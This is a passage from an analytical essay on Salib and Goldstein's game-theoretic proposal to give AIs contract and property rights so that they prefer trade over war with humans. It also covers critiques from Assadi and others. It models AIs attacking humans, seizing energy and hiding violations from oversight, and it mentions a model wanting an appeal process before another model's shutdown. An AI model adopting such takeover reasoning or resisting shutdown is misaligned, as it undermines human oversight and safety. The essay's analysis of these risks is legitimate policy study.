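One first step would be to forbid owners from deleting AIs or changing their goals without consent, while still letting owners decide what work the AIs do. Salib and Goldstein expect this to achieve little, although it does produce peace in one version of their game. In that version, AIs that obey get 1,500, compared with 1,000 from a war, and humans who exploit them get 3,500, compared with 3,000 from leaving them alone.

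But a small change in the payoffs would end this peace. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of the 3,999 would satisfy both sides. To make obedience better than war for AIs, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of it, which would leave them with less than 2,999. Humans would then do better by leaving AIs alone, and AIs left alone would do best by attacking.

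AIs would also have reason to doubt that the protection would last. Every improvement in their treatment requires humans to give something up, so humans are always tempted to reverse the improvement. If AIs are growing stronger, humans may prefer to fight early, as the River people of Brill might if they expected Hill people to overtake them.

### How trade could make peace worth more than victory

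Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for compute, for example, and use the compute for its own goals. The argument has three steps:

1. Without enforceable contracts, a single trade is a small prisoner's dilemma. Once the seller has delivered, the buyer does better by keeping the money. Both expect this, so they do not trade, and each gets 1.
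2. With contracts, a court can make a cheat pay. Each side gets 3 from an honest trade and only 2 if either breaks the agreement, so both keep their word.
3. The two sides can trade again and again, but an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 rounds at 3 each, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

A contract in which humans and AIs only promised not to attack each other would be useless, because after an attack no court would remain to enforce it for the losing side. Small contracts are enforceable, and each gives both sides a reason to keep the peace so they can benefit from the next. Unlike protection from deletion, these contracts also benefit humans, so humans have a reason to keep respecting them.

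The third step ignores discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more rounds, but this is true only if the discount is small enough. If each round's gain is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. With these payoffs, trade is better only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per round. A chance that trade will break down has the same effect as discounting. With one trade a day, the limit allows roughly a one-in-five chance of breakdown each year. Larger gains from each trade would raise this limit.

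War remains possible even with trade, because if one side expects the other to attack, its best response is still to attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, before AIs become dangerous. At that stage humans could still exploit AIs at little risk, so choosing to trade instead would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions.

There is some evidence from conflicts between humans that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research by Saumitra Jha, who found less conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with each other. In a randomised experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Both studies concern people who could expect to keep needing each other, which may not be true of humans and AIs.

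### Property that could pay for a conflict

AIs with property could buy compute, weapons or political influence. Some would probably also earn more than others, and Kuhn and Weidmann found that groups with greater internal inequality were more likely to fight the state. Rich AIs could fund such a fight, which AIs now lack the money to do.

Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would increase the danger only if an AI were already moderately powerful, used its rights to become much stronger, and ended up with nothing to fear from war and nothing to gain from trade. Otherwise, they argue, rights would at worst delay a war that would have happened anyway.

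That reply depends on their model, in which war is practically certain without rights. If war is merely possible, rights could make it rarer and still leave humans worse off. Suppose the chance of war without rights is 20 per cent and humans would lose half of those wars, so the chance of defeat is 10 per cent. If rights cut the chance of war to 12 per cent, but AIs became rich enough to win nine wars out of ten, the chance of defeat would rise to 10.8 per cent.

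Salib and Goldstein would limit this risk by attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. It could also require them to report how they use compute. Fines would deter violations because AIs with rights would have something to lose. Enforcement would be difficult, because an AI strong enough to need these rules might also be able to hide what it was doing.

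### If humans have little left to sell

Trade keeps the peace only while humans have something that AIs want. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to eventually become better than humans at every useful task, but argue that trade could continue because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost earnings. She saves money by paying an accountant $300, even though he takes twice as long.

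An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. If chips are scarce, it might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it can use its chips for more valuable work. But if energy is scarce, humans compete with it, because they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs would then do better to take the energy and let humans starve.

Comparative advantage also does not guarantee wages high enough to live on. An AI would not pay a person more than the work would cost to get done another way, and if a robot could do the job for a few pence, the wage would be lower than that. Humans might still have land, minerals and shares to sell, but could sell each only once.

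In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that property could protect humans even after their work had lost all its value. He compares humans to Alaska, whose wealth is roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other 49 American states could change the constitution and would easily win a war, but he thinks they don't seize this wealth mainly because everyone else would then fear for their own property and the economy would collapse. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave humans' property alone, because other AIs' property might be seized next.

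Assadi recognises that this would not restrain a single AI that overtook all others, or AIs that could coordinate almost perfectly. His argument assumes that many different AIs gain power gradually and become part of the human economy. He gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a sudden jump in capability driven by AIs improving their own software.

AIs might also agree to respect property among themselves but not among humans. Many societies have excluded a group from property protections in this way. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized all the property of its victims, who were often merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal, as Assadi's argument predicts, but the seizures continued. Assadi regards the American removal of the Cherokees as costly to the United States as well, and attributes it partly to racist ideology.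 If so, fear of the economic cost does not always protect a clearly marked group.

Assadi also thinks denying AIs rights would help create that line, because it would give all AIs a common reason to unite against humans. He compares AIs without rights to slaves, whose revolts sometimes led to indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti in 1804. Selway's index gives a rough idea of how far granting AIs rights could blur the line. In the invented population of 1,000 humans and 1,000 AIs, the index for rights was 0. If half the AIs gained rights, it would rise to about 0.42. Whether someone was a human or an AI would then be a much weaker guide to whether they had rights, although AIs without rights could resent those that had them.

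### Owners, opponents and the public

An AI's rights might mostly benefit whoever controls its training. A company could give an AI a bank account and then train it to hand over its earnings. It could also use an AI to hold debts and legal liabilities it wanted to avoid, much as people use shell companies today. Assadi welcomes part of this, arguing that companies would have to train AIs that wanted to repay the cost of creating them, which would give companies a commercial reason to make AIs share human goals. But an AI trained to give away everything it earns would have no more to lose from a war than an AI that owned nothing.

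Trade would keep the peace only if AIs also had rights against their owners, so owners would have to give up much of their control. Salib and Goldstein's model leaves out this loss because it treats humans as a single player. In practice, a few companies would lose valuable property, while everyone would benefit from a lower risk of war.

Hoel and Aguirre object that AI systems are too swarm-like for personhood. This raises a different problem, because a contract needs someone to hold responsible. If an AI could break an agreement through a temporary copy and then delete the copy, a court might not know whom to fine. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AIs, but suggest that copies with the same goals could count as one decision-maker. A court could then fine all the copies together, if it could identify them.

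Public resistance may be the most immediate obstacle, given the state laws against AI personhood and most Americans' unease about AI. Salib and Goldstein argue that their proposal is easier to defend than rights based on AI suffering because humans would gain from it too. But those gains would be spread thinly, while a shopkeeper who lost customers to an AI-owned business would notice the loss and know its cause. Malaysia's experience suggests that shares are easier to equalise when the economy is growing and the better-off group does not become poorer. With AIs, this would probably require sharing the profits of AI with the people whose work it replaces.

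### Wealth or a share in power

Stewart and colleagues give priority to political inclusion. They give the example of Malaysia's Indians, who had a party in the governing coalition but received little development aid despite pockets of severe poverty. In northern Nigeria, political power helped prevent major conflict with the south even though the region remained very deprived.

Salib and Goldstein prioritize wealth and make no strong prediction about whether AIs should have political rights. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants own property and make contracts in countries where they cannot vote. Governments rarely tax these companies and immigrants so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would end the trade that makes them useful.

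The two positions differ partly because they concern different kinds of actor. The rebellions Stewart describes need leaders, whom a government can satisfy with cabinet posts. AIs may not need leaders in the same way, and an AI that wants compute would have little interest in a post unless it helped the AI get compute.

Evidence from human societies still gives reason to doubt that wealth is safe without power. Wealth did not protect Portugal's merchants from the Inquisition, nor did education protect the Igbo in northern Nigeria. A foreign company usually has a home government that can retaliate, and an immigrant can often leave. An AI that depends on human-owned data centres has neither protection. If AIs grew richer each year, a legislature that did not represent them would have more and more to gain by confiscating their property. Salib and Goldstein's model omits this growing incentive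 because it fixes the prize for attacking at 5,000, however much wealth trade creates.

Giving AIs the vote would not solve the problem, because anyone with enough compute could create a million new voters overnight. A narrower political protection would be a right to be heard before a shutdown, like the appeals process that Claude Haiku wanted for another model. But by itself, this right would have the same weakness that Salib and Goldstein find in protection from deletion, namely that it would burden humans and give them nothing in return.
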